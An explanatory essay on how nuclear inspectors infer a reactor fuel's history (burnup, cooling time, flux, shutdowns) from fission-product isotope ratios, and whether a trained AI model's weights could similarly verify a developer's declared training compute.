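# Reading a reactor's history from fission products, and whether a trained model's weights could verify how it was trained

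## What a reactor declaration and a training declaration state

Nuclear inspectors have long worked on how to check an operator's account of a reactor's history against its spent fuel, which is uranium that has been used in the reactor. The fuel's mixture of isotopes (variants of an element that differ in their number of neutrons) depends on how the operator ran the reactor, so inspectors can measure the mixture and compare it with the operator's account. Researchers on AI regulation now ask whether a trained model could similarly be used to check its developer's account of training, which uses amounts of computing that governments have started to regulate. The model is a very long list of numbers produced by training, and it is far less clear how much of the process anyone could recover from them.

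Either check starts from a declaration, meaning what an operator or developer formally states about a facility, a material or a training run.

### Declarations about nuclear fuel

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, uses technical measures called safeguards to check that states keep their nuclear material out of weapons. Most of its safeguards agreements rest on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, to place all their nuclear material under safeguards and to let inspectors verify that they have done so. In its 2024 brochure on safeguards, the IAEA likens nuclear material accounting to a bank audit. An inspector compares a facility's books with the state's reports, then confirms that the material is there. According to its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), the IAEA aims to provide credible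 assurance, not absolute assurance, and to deter violations through the risk of early detection.

Reactor fuel comes in assemblies, bundles of long metal tubes (pins) that hold uranium pellets. *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), the current EU safeguards law, covers anyone who sets up or operates an installation that uses nuclear material. It counts an assembly or even a single pin as an identifiable item.

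For a spent fuel assembly, the operator declares the initial enrichment, the burnup and the date of discharge from the reactor. Initial enrichment is the share of the fresh fuel's uranium that is uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily. Burnup is the energy drawn from the fuel per unit mass of its original uranium, in gigawatt-days per tonne (GWd/tU). The discharge date determines the cooling time, which is the time between the end of irradiation and the measurement. Tobin and Jansson (2013), in *Nondestructive assay options for spent fuel encapsulation*, give the example of a fully burned assembly with 4 percent initial enrichment, a burnup of 45 GWd/tU and five years of cooling.

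Tobin and Jansson wrote for SKB, the Swedish company that plans to seal spent fuel in copper canisters and bury it 500 metres down in bedrock. They expected assemblies to be about 10 to 80 years old when they reached the encapsulation plant. Once workers have loaded a canister, nobody handles its assemblies individually again, so the plant is the last chance to check each declaration. If the check succeeds, the facility uses the operator's figures for fissile material, the isotopes that can sustain a chain reaction, in its accounts. Those accounts therefore depend heavily on the three declared parameters.

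### Correct declarations and complete ones

A declaration can be accurate but leave something out, and safeguards law treats correctness and completeness as separate matters. Under agreements that cover all of a state's nuclear material, the IAEA has the right and the obligation to verify both (IAEA, 2013). A declaration is correct if the declared material exists in the stated form and amount and nobody has diverted it. It is complete if the state has declared all the material and activities it should have.

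The terms "correct" and "complete" also apply to a single assembly. Tobin and Jansson call the declaration correct if the initial enrichment, burnup and cooling time are right, and the assembly complete if no pins have been removed. The IAEA criterion they quote for completeness is looser, requiring assurance only that at least half of the pins are present. The measurement must detect missing pins with at least 90 percent confidence.

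For a whole country, completeness is much harder to establish than correctness, because inspectors don't know whether there is anything undeclared to find, or where it would be. An article in the IAEA's *Bulletin* acknowledges that the agency cannot deal with this problem effectively without a high level of co-operation from the state. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had a clandestine weapons programme, part of it hidden inside its declared nuclear programme. North Korea's first declaration, in 1992, soon led to a dispute. According to the IAEA, its safeguards had worked well on declared material and facilities but had left it poorly equipped to find undeclared ones. It responded with environmental sampling, satellite imagery and, from 1997, an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access in the states that accept it.

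Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reached a similar judgement after reviewing the track record. The older system, designed around declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, while the strengthened system has had no known major failure. A measurement on a declared fuel assembly, no matter how precise, gives no assurance about a reactor that the state never declared.

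### How fuel changes in a reactor

When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a slow neutron, it has about a six in seven chance of splitting, which is called fission. Fission releases heat, a few more neutrons and, almost always, two lighter nuclei. These nuclei, and the ones they later decay into, are called fission products. Otherwise, the uranium-235 nucleus keeps the neutron and becomes uranium-236, which is called neutron capture. Fission products can capture neutrons too.

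Uranium nuclei split in different ways, and some products form far more often than others. A product's fission yield is the average number of its atoms formed per fission. *Determining Reactor Flux from Xenon-136 and Cesium-135 in Spent Fuel* (Hayes and Jungman, 2012) gives a yield of about 7 percent for xenon-136, or about seven atoms per hundred fissions. This yield is cumulative, meaning that it includes atoms formed by the decay of short-lived parent nuclei.

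Most fission products are radioactive. The half-life of an isotope is the time in which half of its atoms decay, and if *N*₀ atoms are present at the start, the number left after a time *t* is

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ · 2^(−*t*/*T*),

where *T* is the half-life. This makes a decaying isotope usable as a clock. Hospitals treat thyroid disease with iodine-131, itself a fission product, whose half-life is about eight days. Suppose a vial arrives with an activity of 800 units. After eight days it will measure 400, after sixteen days 200. A technician who finds it at 100 can infer that 24 days have passed, without looking at the delivery slip, provided that the starting figure of 800 is right.

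That proviso matters for fuel as well. Jaffke, Byerly and colleagues (2017), in *Developing diagnostic tools for low-burnup reactor samples*, infer the exposure of old fuel from its ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238, and the method works only if they know the initial enrichment. For cooling time they use the ratio of two fission products that decay at different speeds. Both amounts grow in proportion to the exposure, so the exposure cancels out of the ratio, and what remains depends mainly on the elapsed time and on which nuclei were splitting. (They count earlier shutdowns of the reactor as part of the cooling time, which not every author does.)

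The more exact term for "exposure" is fluence, the total number of neutrons that pass through the fuel per unit area. Neutron flux is the rate at which they do so. At a steady flux, fluence is flux multiplied by irradiation time, so 10¹³ neutrons per square centimetre per second for 100 days gives about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ neutrons per square centimetre. Twice the flux for half the time gives the same fluence. Fluence interests inspectors because it often goes together with burnup and hence, as Jaffke and colleagues note, with the amount and grade of plutonium in the fuel. Flux depends partly on where the fuel sat in the reactor, and is generally higher near the middle than at the edge.

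Many fission products form through a decay chain, a series in which each radioactive nucleus turns into the next. Iodine-135 decays to xenon-135, which decays to the very long-lived cesium-135. Xenon-135 has a half-life of only 9.14 hours, but it also captures neutrons exceptionally well, which turns it into xenon-136, so capture competes with decay. Hayes and Jungman explain that most of the xenon-135 ends up as cesium-135 at low flux and as xenon-136 at high flux. The ratio of these two end products therefore gives information about the flux long after the xenon-135 has gone.

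### Declarations about a training run

A language model is a large mathematical formula, and its weights are the adjustable numbers in that formula, often many billions of them. They usually start out as random values. Training changes them by gradient descent, which works in small steps. The computer takes a batch of text, has the model predict each next word or word fragment, and scores the errors as a single number, the loss. It then calculates the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction and the rate at which a small change would raise the loss, and moves each weight a little the other way:

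*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* · *g*,

where *g* is the gradient for that batch and *η*, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Developers use refinements of this rule, but all of them repeat such a step a great many times, with fresh data, and each step overwrites the weights from the step before. A copy that the developer saves along the way is a checkpoint. Its everyday use is to let a run resume after a crash.

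Training now has more than one stage. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes two stages at the AI company Anthropic: pretraining on text, then reinforcement learning, in which the model learns to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant, among other things. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

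A developer could declare that number, along with the data, the duration of the run, and the type, number and location of the chips. There is no settled set of parameters comparable to the three for a fuel assembly, and definitions can change the answer considerably. Kaplan's article, which Anthropic published voluntarily on December 4, 2026, is an example. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the company put most of its frontier models at no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and a later clarification established that this covers the stages after pretraining. A reply to the post pointed out that the statement is about "most" of the Claude models released that year, which leaves room for larger ones. The statement can therefore be honest and correct but incomplete. To rely on it, a regulator would need a figure for each model, a rule on which stages count,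 and some assurance that the list of models was complete.

Regulators care about the figure because legal duties now depend on it. The EU, for instance, places extra requirements on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, as Kumar and Manning (2025) describe in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends such limits as a way to pick out models that deserve closer scrutiny. States that might one day agree on limits also have reason to care, because each would want to detect violations by the others quickly and reliably without exposing its own secrets. Baker discusses this tension at length.

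### Evidence from the object and evidence from the process

A verifier can check a declaration against two kinds of evidence. End-state evidence is what remains when the work is finished, such as spent fuel, reactor waste or a model's final weights. Process records are kept during the work, such as a reactor's operating log or a data centre's log. Checkpoints are process records because someone had to save them during the run, even though each is a full set of weights.

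Nuclear fuel inspectors use both surveillance and measurement, and one can sometimes replace the other. Seals and cameras provide what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge between inspections. Under 2010 IAEA guidance, which Tobin and Jansson quote, an assembly needs no new measurement before burial if inspectors have already tested it for missing pins and a double system of containment and surveillance has covered it successfully since then. Most of the Swedish assemblies were not expected to qualify, so the evidence for them has to come from the fuel itself. End-state evidence is most useful when the record has a gap or the verifier has no reason to trust it.

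Proposals for AI focus mainly on the process. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have each company keep a database of all its computing, with the chip-hours of every workload and details such as the model and data involved. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic announces a plan to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief for policymakers, judges that outsiders can verify the amount of compute and the provenance of training data now or in the near future. It names four routes: audits by people, tamper-resistant software trails, mechanisms in the hardware, and protection for whistleblowers. The Board does not list reading a model's history from its finished weights, and it considers current techniques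 for understanding models' inner workings too weak to verify those workings reliably to other parties.

### When several histories fit

End-state evidence can be non-unique, meaning that two or more histories would leave the same measured result. A candle that burns down two centimetres an hour and has lost ten centimetres may have burned for five hours on one evening, or for one hour on each of five evenings. Anyone with a ruler can work out the total burning time, but not which history occurred, however finely the ruler is marked, because both leave a stub of the same length. Measurement error shrinks as the measurement improves, but better instruments cannot always resolve non-uniqueness. A different kind of trace can help, such as five spent matches beside the candlestick.

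Hayes and Jungman found that the ratio of cesium-135 to cesium-137 in reactor fuel depends on the flux and on the number of reactor shutdowns divided by the total irradiation time. At equal flux, twenty days of irradiation with one shutdown at the end therefore leaves the same cesium ratio as a hundred days with five shutdowns. Hayes and Jungman distinguish the two cases with a second isotope ratio, which depends only on the fluence or the number of fissions. The equivalent for a trained model would be two runs that used very different amounts of compute but ended in the same weights, with nothing like the second isotope ratio to tell them apart.

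## How fission products record the way fuel was irradiated

A computer simulation can use the composition of the fresh fuel and the way the operator ran the reactor to predict which isotopes the spent fuel will contain. An inspector faces the inverse problem of working back from measured isotopes to the history. Favalli, Vo and colleagues measured fuel at the Swedish interim store Clab and approached this problem in *Determining Initial Enrichment, Burnup, and Cooling Time of Pressurized-Water-Reactor Spent Fuel Assemblies*. They used model functions, which are formulas that predict a measured quantity for any combination of declared initial enrichment, burnup and cooling time. Nobody knows the exact general form of these functions, so the team used simple approximations. Most of the quantities in them are ratios between two isotopes.

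### Why inspectors use ratios

Many fission products emit gamma rays, and the energy of a gamma ray identifies the isotope that emitted it. Counting gamma rays is fairly easy, but *Nondestructive Assay Methods for Irradiated Nuclear Fuels* (Hsue, Crane and colleagues, 1978), a review for IAEA safeguards, explains that converting the count into a number of atoms is much harder. The inspector needs to know how often the isotope emits that gamma ray when it decays, how efficient the detector is, how long the fuel has cooled, and how much of the radiation the fuel absorbed.

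Hsue and colleagues considered the correction for absorption probably the most uncertain factor in measuring a whole assembly. In a pin one centimetre thick, the uranium oxide stops about 37 percent of the main gamma rays from cesium-137. In a square assembly of 64 pins under water, the detector registers only about 1 percent of the cesium-137 activity in the four central pins. Changing the detector's angle by ten degrees altered a reading from the side of an assembly by 30 percent, but a reading from the corner by only about 1.5 percent. To correct for absorption, the inspector needs a calculation of how burnup varied from pin to pin, even though burnup is what the inspector is trying to check.

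A ratio avoids much of this. For two isotopes *a* and *b*, Favalli and colleagues give the ratio of the numbers of atoms as

*N*ₐ/*N*_b = (*C*ₐ/*C*_b) · (*T*ₐ/*T*_b) · (*B*_b/*B*ₐ) · (*ε*_b/*ε*ₐ),

where *C* is the count rate, *T* the half-life, *B* the share of decays that emit the gamma ray, and *ε* the overall efficiency of detection at that energy, including absorption in the fuel. Half-lives and emission shares come from reference tables. The efficiencies enter only as a ratio, so whatever changes both by the same factor cancels out, such as the distance to the detector. The fuel's own radiation supplies the rest. An isotope that emits gamma rays at several energies does so in known proportions, and any departure from those proportions in the measured spectrum shows how efficiency varies with energy.

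A laboratory mass spectrometer sorts atoms by mass, so it can measure isotopes that emit almost no gamma rays. Comparing isotopes of the same element also helps, because they behave almost identically in chemical processes. Losing half the cesium in a sample, for example, hardly changes the ratio of its isotopes. According to Hayes and Jungman, laboratories can measure the ratio of cesium-135 to cesium-137 to within 1 percent in very small samples and to better than one part in ten thousand in large ones.

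Absolute amounts can still be useful. Favalli and colleagues use the count rate of cesium-137 alone to compare burnup between assemblies, but only those they measured in the same geometry.

### Why isotopes differ in what they reveal

Cesium-137 comes close to the ideal burnup monitor that Hsue and colleagues describe. It captures few neutrons, its 30-year half-life is long compared with the time fuel spends in a reactor, and its fission yield is nearly the same for the two main isotopes that split, at 6.26 percent for uranium-235 and 6.65 percent for plutonium-239. The amount of cesium-137 therefore rises almost in proportion to burnup, even as plutonium builds up in the fuel and accounts for a growing share of the fissions.

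Ruthenium-106 has a fission yield of 0.39 percent from uranium-235 and 4.48 percent from plutonium-239, so a given amount could have come from many uranium fissions or far fewer plutonium fissions. This makes it a poor measure of total burnup, but it helps estimate the share of fissions that came from plutonium.

An isotope's half-life also affects which part of the fuel's history it records. A short-lived isotope soon decays as fast as it forms, so its amount reflects only recent operation. For fuel pebbles that pass through the reactor several times, *Burnup Measurement using Bent Crystal Diffraction Spectrometers for Pebble Bed Reactors* (2025) associates neptunium-239, with a half-life of 2.36 days, with the short-term history of fission. Neptunium-239 is not itself a fission product, but forms after uranium-238 captures a neutron. The same study ranks cerium-144, which has a half-life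 of 285 days, as the second most informative isotope for total burnup.

*Fuel burnup analysis of the TRIGA Mark II Reactor* (2015) reports calculations for a research reactor in Italy in which fission products build up in three patterns. Cesium-133, which is stable, increases almost linearly with operating time. Samarium-149 absorbs neutrons so readily that it levels off, at an amount that depends on the neutron flux. Europium-155 decays noticeably whenever the reactor is off, so its amount depends strongly on how long the shutdowns last.

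Hayes (2024), in *Applications of Fission*, considers reactors whose fuel is dissolved in molten salt, which leaves inspectors no rods to sample. Xenon gas escapes from the salt during processing. The ratio of xenon-134 to xenon-135 in the fuel rises with burnup, because xenon-134 is stable and accumulates while xenon-135 stays at a steady level. Xenon can also help to check what a reactor was used for. Producing medical isotopes takes only three or four days, which is too short for many radioactive xenon isotopes to level off. *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017) proposes using the ratios of these isotopes to verify that reprocessed material is consistent with medical isotope production.

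Favalli and colleagues work with five isotopes:

| Isotope | Half-life | How it mainly forms | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cesium-137 | 30.1 years | Fission and decay | Burnup |
| Europium-154 | 8.59 years | Neutron capture by europium-153 | Burnup, enrichment and cooling time, for fuel cooled up to about 50 years |
| Cesium-134 | 2.06 years | Neutron capture by cesium-133 | The same, for fuel cooled less than about 20 years |
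| Ruthenium-106 | 1.02 years | Fission and decay | Better accuracy for fuel cooled less than about 8 years |
| Cerium-144 | 0.78 years | Fission and decay | Better accuracy for fuel cooled less than about 8 years |

In older samples, the short-lived fission products have decayed away. For these samples, *Determination of initial fuel state and number of reactor shutdowns* uses long-lived and stable isotopes of ruthenium and cesium, which can still provide information on flux, irradiation time and cooling time.

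### Products that accumulate and then decay

The simplest fission products accumulate as nuclei split and afterwards only decay. Jaffke and colleagues call these products linear, because their amounts are proportional to the fluence, and set three conditions for them. The half-life must be long compared with the irradiation, so that little of the product decays while the reactor is running. The cumulative fission yield must be large. The product's radioactive parents must decay quickly enough to reach a steady level during irradiation, so that one cumulative yield can represent the whole decay chain. In the uranium the team studied, which had declared irradiation times of 85 hours or less, krypton-85, antimony-125, cesium-137 and europium-155 met these conditions.

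The activity of a linear product, meaning the number of decays per second, is then

*A* = *λ* · *Φ* · *Y* · e^(−*λT*c),

where *Φ* is the fluence and *T*c the cooling time. The decay constant *λ* equals 0.693 divided by the half-life. *Y* is shorthand here for the product's yield from each fissioning isotope, weighted by how much of that isotope the fuel contained and how readily it split. Dividing the activity of one linear product by that of another removes the fluence:

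*A*ₐ/*A*_b = (*λ*ₐ*Y*ₐ)/(*λ*_b*Y*_b) · e^(−(*λ*ₐ − *λ*_b)*T*c).

Solving for the cooling time gives

*T*c = 1/(*λ*_b − *λ*ₐ) · ln[(*A*ₐ/*A*_b) · (*λ*_b*Y*_b)/(*λ*ₐ*Y*ₐ)].

Suppose two isotopes with half-lives of 30 years and 3 years start out equally active. After 30 years, the first has half its activity left, while the second has gone through ten half-lives and has about a thousandth left. Their ratio has risen from 1 to 512, so even a rough measurement dates the sample well. Strontium-90 and cesium-137 would be a bad pair for dating because they decay at almost the same rate. Their ratio barely changes, so a small error in measuring it causes a large error in the estimated age.

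The formula still has one unknown, because *Y* depends on the mixture of uranium and plutonium that was splitting. Chemical analysis gives the mixture at the end of irradiation, but the mixture changed as the fuel was irradiated. Jaffke and colleagues therefore average it over the fluence, which they infer from the uranium in a separate step. When the initial enrichment is unknown, they can use the ratio of uranium-236 to uranium-235, but at very low burnup the fuel contains too little uranium-236 to measure reliably.

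Reactors stop and start, so the team also calculated the effect of splitting the irradiation into many runs with pauses between them. For reasonable schedules, the final activity differed by about 1 percent or less from that of one continuous run followed by one cooling period. Antimony-125 deviated more when most of the decay time came early, which the team thought unlikely for its samples. Because the schedule has so little effect, the clock is robust, but a linear product gives almost no information about the schedule.

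To test the formulas, Jaffke and colleagues simulated more than 70 cases with different fluxes, irradiation times, cooling times and shutdowns, then tried to recover those inputs. They recovered the fluence to within about 0.5 percent. For cooling time, the maximum overall error was 4.02 percent with cesium-137 and europium-155, 3.40 percent with europium-155 and antimony-125, and 0.63 percent with cesium-137 and antimony-125. Nearly all of the cooling-time error came from variation in the fluence, and the number of shutdowns contributed 0.1 percent at most. The pairs that included europium-155 gave larger errors because it captures neutrons more readily and its yield differs greatly between uranium and plutonium. A fuller calculation that accounted for plutonium buildup could remove most of the error.

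These percentages measure how closely a short formula reproduces a detailed simulation. They don't include measurement error or chemical changes in the sample, and they would not reveal an error that the formula and the simulation share, such as a wrong fission yield. They were also calculated for brief irradiations, whereas commercial fuel normally spends four years or more in the reactor. Cesium-137 has a half-life much longer than that, but antimony-125 has a shorter one, and Hsue and colleagues note that an isotope whose half-life is shorter than the irradiation needs a correction for the reactor's power history.

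### Products that form by neutron capture

Fission produces hardly any cesium-134 or europium-154 directly. They form when the stable fission products cesium-133 and europium-153 each capture a neutron. Making an atom of cesium-134 this way therefore takes two neutrons, one to split a heavy nucleus and another for the capture.

Huber and Jaffke (2015), in *Neutron capture and the antineutrino yield from nuclear reactors*, work out the consequence for technetium-100, which forms by capture on technetium-99. The stock of technetium-99 grows with flux times irradiation time. The rate of capture is proportional to that stock and also to the flux, so technetium-100 forms at a rate proportional to

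*T*(irradiation) × *φ*²,

where *φ* is the flux. Doubling the flux and halving the time leaves the fluence unchanged but doubles this rate. Huber and Jaffke call such isotopes nonlinear.

Technetium-100 lasts only seconds, so its amount follows its current rate of production, while cesium-134 lasts for years and accumulates. To a first approximation, the amount of cesium-134 grows with the square of burnup and the amount of cesium-137 grows in proportion to burnup, so the ratio of cesium-134 to cesium-137 rises with burnup. Favalli and colleagues model this ratio as a linear function of burnup multiplied by an exponential decay in cooling time. The same ratio could therefore come from highly burned fuel that has cooled for a long time or from less burned fuel that has cooled for a shorter time. Europium-154 decays about four times more slowly than cesium-134, so a second ratio, of europium-154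 to cesium-137, helps to separate burnup from cooling time.

The amounts of capture products also depend on the fuel's initial enrichment. Bosler, Phillips and colleagues (1982) point out in *Production of Actinide Isotopes in Simulated PWR Fuel*, a study of heavier elements, that fuel with less uranium-235 needs a higher flux to deliver the same power and a higher fluence to reach the same burnup. More neutrons pass through this fuel for every fission, so its fission products have more opportunity to capture one. This has little effect on the amount of cesium-137.

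This extra information depends more on circumstances. Phillips, Barnes and Bement (1979), in *Correlation of the Cesium-134/Cesium-137 Ratio to Fast Reactor Burnup*, found that the cesium ratio followed burnup well within a single assembly from a fast reactor, which runs on fast neutrons. But the calibration line differed significantly between assemblies, and each line had to come from independent measurements of burnup. In the samples that Jaffke and colleagues analysed, neutron exposure was so low that cesium-134 and europium-154 were too scarce to use.

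### Xenon-135 and the neutron flux

Hayes and Jungman based their method on xenon-135, which either decays to cesium-135 or captures a neutron and becomes xenon-136. The likelihood of capture depends on the cross section, the effective target area that a nucleus presents to a passing neutron. Xenon-135 has an unusually large cross section for slow neutrons, 2.6 million barns, where a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres.

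At a steady flux, the share of xenon-135 that captures a neutron before it can decay is

*φσ*/(*λ* + *φσ*),

where *σ* is the cross section and *λ* the decay constant of xenon-135. With the published values, this share is about 11 percent at a flux of 10¹² neutrons per square centimetre per second, 55 percent at 10¹³ and 93 percent at 10¹⁴. The balance tips within the range at which real reactors operate.

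To detect the shift, Hayes and Jungman compare xenon-136 with xenon-134, whose amount depends only on the number of fissions. Their steady-state formula is

*N*₁₃₆/*N*₁₃₄ = (*f*₁₃₆/*f*₁₃₄) · [1 + (*f*₁₃₅/*f*₁₃₆) · *φσ*/(*λ* + *φσ*)],

where each *f* is the cumulative fission yield of the xenon isotope with that mass number. The 1 in the brackets stands for xenon-136 that forms by fission and decay, and the second term for the part that comes from capture. At very low flux the second term vanishes. At very high flux almost all the xenon-135 ends up as xenon-136, and the ratio can rise no further. Between 10¹² and 5 × 10¹⁴ it changes by a factor of about two, with the greatest sensitivity at the lower end.

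Earlier studies of xenon from reprocessing left out xenon-136 because it seemed too hard to interpret without the reactor's power history. Hayes and Jungman simulated a reactor whose flux switched between 5 × 10¹² and 10¹³, every 12 hours in one case and every 15 days in another. In both cases the xenon ratio was close to that for a constant flux of 7.5 × 10¹², the average. The ratio is therefore a good measure of average flux but of little use for working out how the flux varied. At fluxes well above 10¹⁴, even the estimate of the average becomes somewhat distorted.

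### Shutdowns and the cesium ratio

The other branch leads to cesium-135, which Hayes and Jungman compare with cesium-137. During steady operation the ratio depends on the share of xenon-135 that decays. When the reactor shuts down, the neutrons disappear and capture stops. All the xenon-135 still in the fuel, along with the iodine-135 that would have turned into it, then decays to cesium-135. Each shutdown thus adds an extra portion:

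*N*(Cs-135)/*N*(Cs-137) = (*f*ᵢ/*f*₁₃₇) · [*λ*/(*λ* + *φσ*) + *φσ*/(*λ* + *φσ*) · *P*/(*λ*ᵢ*T*) · (1 + *λ*ᵢ/(*λ* + *φσ*))].

Here *f*ᵢ and *λ*ᵢ are the yield and decay constant of iodine-135, *f*₁₃₇ is the yield of cesium-137, *T* is the total irradiation time and *P* is the number of shutdowns, including the final one. The formula assumes that the flux is constant during each run and that each pause is long enough for all the iodine-135 and xenon-135 to decay.

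At low flux, the first term in the brackets dominates and shutdowns hardly matter. Above a flux of about 5 × 10¹³, the first term is small enough that the extra portions from shutdowns become noticeable. The cesium ratio is the better indicator at high flux because it changes by a factor of about 50 over the range in which the xenon ratio doubles. Shutdowns also lower the xenon ratio slightly, but the correction there is small compared with the constant 1.

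Hayes and Jungman compared both formulas with data that W. J. Maeck and colleagues published in 1978. Maeck's group had irradiated targets of highly enriched uranium in two test reactors in Idaho. They placed the targets at different distances from the middle of the core, which gave fluxes from 6 × 10¹² to 1.5 × 10¹⁴. In one reactor, they irradiated some targets for 20 days and others for about 180 days over a 320-day period. In the other, they irradiated targets for about 100 days over a 335-day period that included several shutdowns.

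The measured ratio of cesium-137 to cesium-135 rose roughly in line with the flux, as the theory predicts. At high flux it rose more slowly than the curve for a single shutdown, and Hayes attributes the difference to the additional shutdowns. The data are good evidence that the ratio depends on flux, but they are a weaker test of whether it can be used to count shutdowns, because Hayes describes the number only as "several" for one reactor and "unspecified" for the other. Hayes and Jungman drew curves for one and five shutdowns, and gave no average error for the fit.

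Hayes and Jungman also checked the formulas against full simulations with initial enrichments of 3, 20 and 99.9 percent. Enrichment changed the two ratios by at most 3 percent, and only at very high flux, where plutonium contributes many of the fissions. All the simulated irradiations lasted 100 days. The formulas ignore all neutron captures except those on xenon-135, and they warn that other captures are no longer negligible after about a year. Commercial fuel stays in the reactor several times longer.

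### Separating histories that share a ratio

The cesium formula contains the number of shutdowns, *P*, and the irradiation time, *T*, only as the ratio *P*/*T*. It therefore cannot distinguish twenty days with one shutdown from a hundred days with five, because *P*/*T* is 1/20 in both cases. Measuring the xenon ratio as well does not separate the two histories, because its correction for shutdowns also contains *P*/*T*.

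A quantity that depends only on fluence does separate them. At equal flux, fuel irradiated for a hundred days has received five times the fluence of fuel irradiated for twenty. Hayes and Jungman recommend the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, which grows with fluence and depends very little on flux or initial enrichment. They compare 75 days of irradiation with one shutdown to 150 days with two shutdowns, and the two cases are clearly separate when plotted against the plutonium ratio.

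Hayes notes that the plutonium ratio depends slightly on flux, especially at high flux, because plutonium-239 forms through neptunium-239, which takes a few days to decay. Jaffke and colleagues decided against using plutonium-239 for their very lightly irradiated samples because its growth in them depended on both flux and fluence. Even with an ideal measure of fluence, some histories would be indistinguishable, because the cesium formula includes the number of shutdowns but not when they happened.

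Inspectors sometimes have only the gas that fuel releases during reprocessing, and no plutonium to measure. For those cases, Hayes suggests monitoring the reactor from outside with an antineutrino detector. Fission products emit antineutrinos as they decay, and these particles pass through almost anything. Detectors at the San Onofre power station and at a research reactor in Oak Ridge have accurately recorded when the reactors there were on and off. Such a detector would give the irradiation time and the number of shutdowns, but this is a process record, so someone has to install the detector beforehand and keep it running for the whole irradiation.

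Another option is to measure more fission products. NSSPI's *Transparency Methods Development using Fission Product Signatures*, a project at Texas A&M University, addressed inspectors' inability to tell apart two batches of fuel with the same burnup, reactor type and enrichment. *Fission Product Signatures from Variations in Reactor Power History* (Sweeney and Charlton, 2011) describes the project's simulations, which held burnup constant while varying the power level and the number and length of shutdowns. In every case but one, at least one ratio differed from the base case by 20 percent or more, and some differences reached 300 percent. The proposed use is to confirm the identity of an assembly at a reprocessing plant, which is easier than reconstructing an unknown history because the inspector can compare the measurement with a declared power history. Without a declaration, Bayesian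 reconstruction can assign probabilities to many possible histories.

### What the inference assumes

All these formulas take their constants from nuclear data, in which half-lives are well known but fission yields are less certain. In one set of recommended yields in *IRDFF-II* (2019), a reference library for neutron measurements, the uncertainty is 2.2 percent for cesium-137 and 7.8 percent for ruthenium-106. Non-proliferation monitoring uses its own standardised yields, and an international project under the IAEA has been working to improve the recommended values. Switching between the major yield libraries made no significant difference for the isotopes that Jaffke and colleagues examined.

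The inference also depends on the type of reactor, because the speed of the neutrons affects how often nuclei split and how often they capture neutrons. Even Maeck's two test reactors differed, with about 0.18 captures for each fission of uranium-235 in one and 0.215 in the other. Among power reactors, Bosler and colleagues found the pressurised-water type easier to model than the boiling-water type, in which steam bubbles and control materials make burnup vary along the fuel. Some methods need very little background information. A Swedish report on boiling-water fuel, *Non destructive assay of spent BWR fuel with high resolution gamma ray*, found that inspectors who know only the fuel type can determine burnup to 3.2 percent and cooling time to 170 days, if the fuel has cooled for less than 20 years. For cooling times of up to 50 years, the figures are 6 percent and two years.

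Finally, the sample has to represent the fuel. Zirconium, cerium and europium mostly stay where they form, but other elements move around inside hot fuel. Hsue and colleagues cite measurements in which ruthenium-106 was 20 times more concentrated at the centre of a pellet than at its edge. Cesium moves towards the edge, and published ratios of edge to centre concentration range from 10 to 1,000. Using two isotopes of the same element does not always solve the problem, because they can form through decay chains that include different elements. Hsue and colleagues describe fast-reactor pins in which the ratio of cesium-134 to cesium-137 varied along the length. The researchers who measured it thought cesium-137 had moved mainly as cesium, whereas the distribution of cesium-134 reflected earlier movement of iodine or xenon.

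Gases can escape from the fuel, so Jaffke and colleagues excluded krypton-85 from their cooling-time ratios. To check whether other elements had moved or escaped, they calculated the cooling time from several pairs of elements and looked for disagreement between the results. The results disagreed for most of the ten archived samples the team later analysed.

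## Measurements on spent fuel whose history was declared

Researchers know the history of simulated fuel exactly, but for real fuel they rely on the operator's records, which are good but not perfect. The declared burnup, for example, comes from the operator's own reactor simulation, and Gauld, Hu and colleagues put its accuracy at 2 to 3 percent in *In-Field Performance Testing of the Fork Detector for Quantitative Spent Fuel Verification*. Studies on commercial fuel treat these records as correct, so they cannot show that a measurement is more accurate than the records. Routine inspections also rely less on isotope ratios than the physics might suggest.

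### Routine inspections

The IAEA inspects spent fuel worldwide, and in the EU it shares the work with Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. The Euratom Treaty requires the European Commission to make sure that nobody diverts civil nuclear material (European Commission, 2025). The IAEA reports carrying out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, for all kinds of nuclear material and not only spent fuel.

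According to Gauld and colleagues, safeguards on spent fuel rely primarily on containment and surveillance (seals, barriers and cameras), combined with counting the assemblies and measuring them at certain points. Inspectors must measure an assembly before it goes somewhere hard to reach, such as a repository or a dry storage cask (a heavy container for fuel that has left the pool). They may also have to measure it if a gap in surveillance has broken the continuity of knowledge.

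Inspectors have practical reasons to rely on seals and cameras. Clab alone holds more than 30,000 assemblies. Measuring an assembly also shows its state only on that day, whereas an intact seal is evidence about the whole period since an inspector attached it. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), a report by its director general, ranks containment and sealing among the most important parts of verification. It reports availability above 99.9 percent for the agency's digital cameras, electronic seals and measuring systems in the year to June 2025. Such systems helped preserve continuity of knowledge in Ukraine, where inspectors could not always reach the facilities. By the end of 2024, five facilities in four states had a laser system that detects anyone entering a storage area, so inspectors there do not have to seal every cask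 separately.

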